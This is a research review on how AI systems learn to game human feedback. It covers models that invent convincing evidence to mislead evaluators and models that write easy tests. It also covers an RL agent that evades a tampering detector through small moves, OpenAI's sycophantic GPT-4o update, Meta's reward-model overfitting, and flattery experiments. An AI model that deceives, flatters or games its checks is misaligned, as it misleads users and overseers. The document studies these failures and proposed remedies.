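After the model was trained on task-specific judgments, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

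The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. Training made the invented evidence more convincing, and the model's arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions. After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed ratings, rather than the training method, caused the problem. The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because there weren't enough human judgments to train on. The researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, to imitate how people check code. The short time limits also matter, since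 the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and few people could carefully read that much in three minutes.

These models exploited weaknesses that people share. They knew nothing about the individual evaluators, so they couldn't single out the gullible ones as the therapy model did. The study also didn't measure whether the evaluators changed in any lasting way, so, like Williams and colleagues' results, it is evidence of feedback gaming. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, found a related problem in controlled tests. According to its summary, models learned shortcuts such as overstating how likely their answers were to be correct, sometimes while their ordinary performance scores held steady or improved.

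### Competing for an audience

Approval can also come from people who never gave the model an instruction, such as customers and voters. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who compared two messages and chose one. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained them to predict the audience's stated reasons. Another model then checked the messages for problems, with these results for that version:

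| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

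Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of social media disinformation, which fell. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou emphasize the relative changes, including a 188.6% increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, but most of the absolute changes are small.

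El and Zou interpret the results as a trade-off between honesty and competitive success, but the evidence for it is uneven. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading, while their win rate against the untrained model rose by only about half a percentage point. In a separate check, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Training on a simulated audience therefore made Llama's pitches more persuasive to real people, but the comparison doesn't show that false claims persuaded them.

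### Rating an action other than the one taken

The experiments above reward a model for the reaction to what it has just done, so an action that distorts the reaction can raise its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to break that connection. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other. The algorithm then adjusts the probability of the rated action according to its rating, and learns nothing directly from the one the agent carried out.

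For example, suppose the supervisor would give honest work a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but any act of tampering adds 10 to the rating that arrives next. If the agent tampers with probability *p*, the average ratings are:

| Action | Ordinary approval training | Decoupled, tampering raises every rating | Decoupled, tampering raises only its own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 + 10*p* | 1 |
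| Tampering | 10 | 10*p* | 10*p* |

In ordinary approval training, tampering outscores honest work 10 to 1. With decoupling, the bonus from tampering is just as likely to be added when the supervisor is rating honest work as when the supervisor is rating tampering. Honest work therefore stays ahead by one point however often the agent tampers. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is then the same as without tampering.

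The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. This would fit a user whom the AI has put in a generous mood, but persuasion is usually more selective. An assistant might convince a user that a particular kind of advice is good, which would raise the ratings of only that advice. The last column shows that tampering then wins once *p* exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that decoupling may still work if the agent rarely tries them. But an assistant that starts with a strong tendency to flatter could already be trying them too often for decoupling to work.

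They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, designed for studying tampering. The agent collects apples, and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that it can push around. The main results were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
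| Ordinary RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it, but most of the improvement over ordinary RL came with the switch to one-step approval. An agent trained that way tampered when it came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

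The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network that had learned the value of each action from the true rewards. Its ratings already reflected which actions would lead to reward later, and the agent could corrupt those ratings only by moving blocks. A human supervisor would have to judge actions whose consequences they never see, and could be talked into misjudging them.

Google DeepMind researchers applied the one-step approach to language models in 2025 with a method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer rates how useful each step seems for the future, and later outcomes don't affect the step's reward. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, which is much like choosing an easier instruction for itself. MONA removed that incentive, because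 passing the tests later no longer improved the score for writing them. Like other methods with short horizons, MONA still rewards influence that works within a single step.

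## Evidence from deployed systems and real users

Companies collect reactions from millions of users and use some of this feedback to train or select their systems. These users are real, unlike the simulated ones in Williams and colleagues' experiments, but outsiders can't repeat the training with the feedback left out to see what difference it made. The most direct case comes from OpenAI, which added users' ratings to a chatbot's training in spring 2025 and withdrew the new version within days.

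### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

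According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models with several weighted reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

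OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how a small change in them could matter. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 70% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If it carries 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training favors flattery even though users' tastes have not changed.

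OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well.

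Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block a launch over problems with deception or personality, even when user trials look good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces part of the company's first statement, in which OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

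OpenAI used real users' ratings in training here, and the model became more sycophantic, as one would expect from the simulations. But OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no experiment in which it removed only the ratings. It calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the size of the change. The episode is at most a case of feedback gaming, since OpenAI presents no evidence that the model planned to win approval or changed what users valued.

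### Meta's chatbot characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta, gives more detail about what goes wrong when users' reactions serve as a reward. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users for a week each. Seven increased both measures, regularity by up to 8.8% and amount of use by up to 19.4%.

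A week of engagement can't directly tell a training algorithm which reply was good, so the team trained other models to score individual replies. The main one, a preference model, learned from annotators who compared replies and picked the more engaging. Others learned from real users' behavior to predict, for example, whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still judged them unsuitable as direct rewards for RL, because users' reactions often depend on something other than the quality of the latest reply:

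| What happens in conversations | What the predictor learns to favor |
|---|---|
| Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer | Long answers instead of questions |
| Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end, amid thanks and good-nights | Flattery and pleasantries |
| The balance of good and bad ratings differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation | Certain kinds of conversation |
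| Users have already shown satisfaction or annoyance in earlier turns | Replies that follow a pleasant exchange |

The first bias would teach a chatbot to avoid clarifying questions because few people reward them. Armstrong and colleagues' simulated child also avoided such questions, but for a different reason.

The second bias could produce sycophancy even if nobody likes being flattered. A user who is pleased with the chatbot's help may click the thumbs-up while saying goodbye, and the predictor then attributes the rating to the goodbye. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. If the same thing happened at OpenAI, training on the ratings might have made ChatGPT sycophantic even if users didn't like flattery.

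Version 12 shows that training too hard on a learned score can reduce engagement. On conversations from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta tested the version on real users, regularity barely changed and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team blames overfitting, saying that RL had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Nie and colleagues do not say that version 12 trained directly on predicted thumbs-ups or continuations, so its failure is evidence about learned rewards in general. It is also nearly the opposite of user manipulation, because the chatbot exploited errors in a model of people's reactions while real users became less engaged.

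The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It uses the thumbs-up and continuation predictions only to help rank candidate replies, the best of which become examples for later training. This doesn't remove the biases, but it is probably safer because ranking can choose only among replies that existing models already produce, whereas RL can keep moving a model toward whatever raises the score.

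In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so it could no longer favor them. The chatbot's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A model could become more flattering in the same way without being rewarded for flattery, which makes it harder to tell whether the reward caused a bad habit.

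Meta's training also optimizes over two time spans. RL improves one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, so the model has little chance to learn a strategy that takes several turns. But Meta judges whole versions of the model by a week of engagement, and selecting them this way could favor slower kinds of influence even if no model plans them. The report contains no evidence that this happened. It doesn't examine whether the extra conversation benefited people or changed what they wanted, and they may simply have enjoyed better characters.

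### How people rate answers that influence them

Neither company published a breakdown of which answers users rated highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so, using conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might agree that a user is the target of a conspiracy, declare a partner toxic, or write every message in a courtship. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

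The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over about a year. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had apparently acted or made judgments against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings can therefore discourage influence that people notice and dislike, but a person who still believes a falsehood has no reason to complain. Carroll and colleagues' final-reward objective has the same weakness, because it uses only the person's judgment after they have changed.

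This comparison can't show that the risky replies caused the good ratings. Many of these users were asking for validation or instructions, and they might have liked a more careful reply just as much. The ratings also cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them. The language model that did the classifying usually came close to human judgments, but it made mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether such preferences carry over into a model used for training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and drew up to 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the replies that scored highest on a standard preference model, which developers had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies. A preference model therefore doesn't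 necessarily reward the disempowering behavior that users rate highly, though this one did little to discourage it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments, which can show whether flattery itself changes people and their ratings. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

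In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized their behavior. One of these also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive reply, in points on seven-point scales:

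| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The supportive reply changed how people judged their own conduct and also got better ratings. Participants rated replies lower when they thought an AI had written them, but those replies influenced them just as much.

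In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from users disliking condemnation rather than liking flattery. The researchers had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as support. They measured intentions after one session and did not check whether anyone later apologized or came back to the chatbot.

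Even with a perfect comparison, these results would show only that flattery could raise ratings, not that a model would learn to flatter from them. The researchers instructed the live chatbot to be sycophantic, and no model in the experiments learned from participants' ratings. Participants may have given higher ratings simply because they enjoyed hearing that they were right, rather than because their view of the conflict had changed.

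### Do recommender systems change people's views?

Longer-term evidence comes from social media, where an algorithm chooses what people see over weeks or years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on X in the summer of 2023. X offered a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

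The results depended on which feed people had used before. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
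| Partisanship and hostility toward the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and they were small. For example, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Party loyalty and hostility did not change in either direction.

An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had found that switching off their algorithms had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for both results. On X, the algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and people who switched it on began following more of these accounts. They would keep seeing those posts after switching it off again, so an experiment that only switches an algorithm off could miss an influence it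 has already had. Carroll and colleagues' model similarly includes a change between states of mind that goes only one way.

The difference could also come from the participants. Only 24% had been using the chronological feed, which required an active choice, and the people who chose it may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers didn't measure. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. The result applies to one platform in one summer, and the company could change its algorithm at any time.

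For user manipulation, the most important unanswered question is why opinions shifted. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one, so the algorithm may have favored popular posts and moved opinions as a side effect. The platform owner's preferences may also have contributed. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, the system changed users' politics and got more clicks as a result. To show the same on X, researchers would need evidence that changed views made people more engaged, and that the algorithm had learned to choose posts for that effect.
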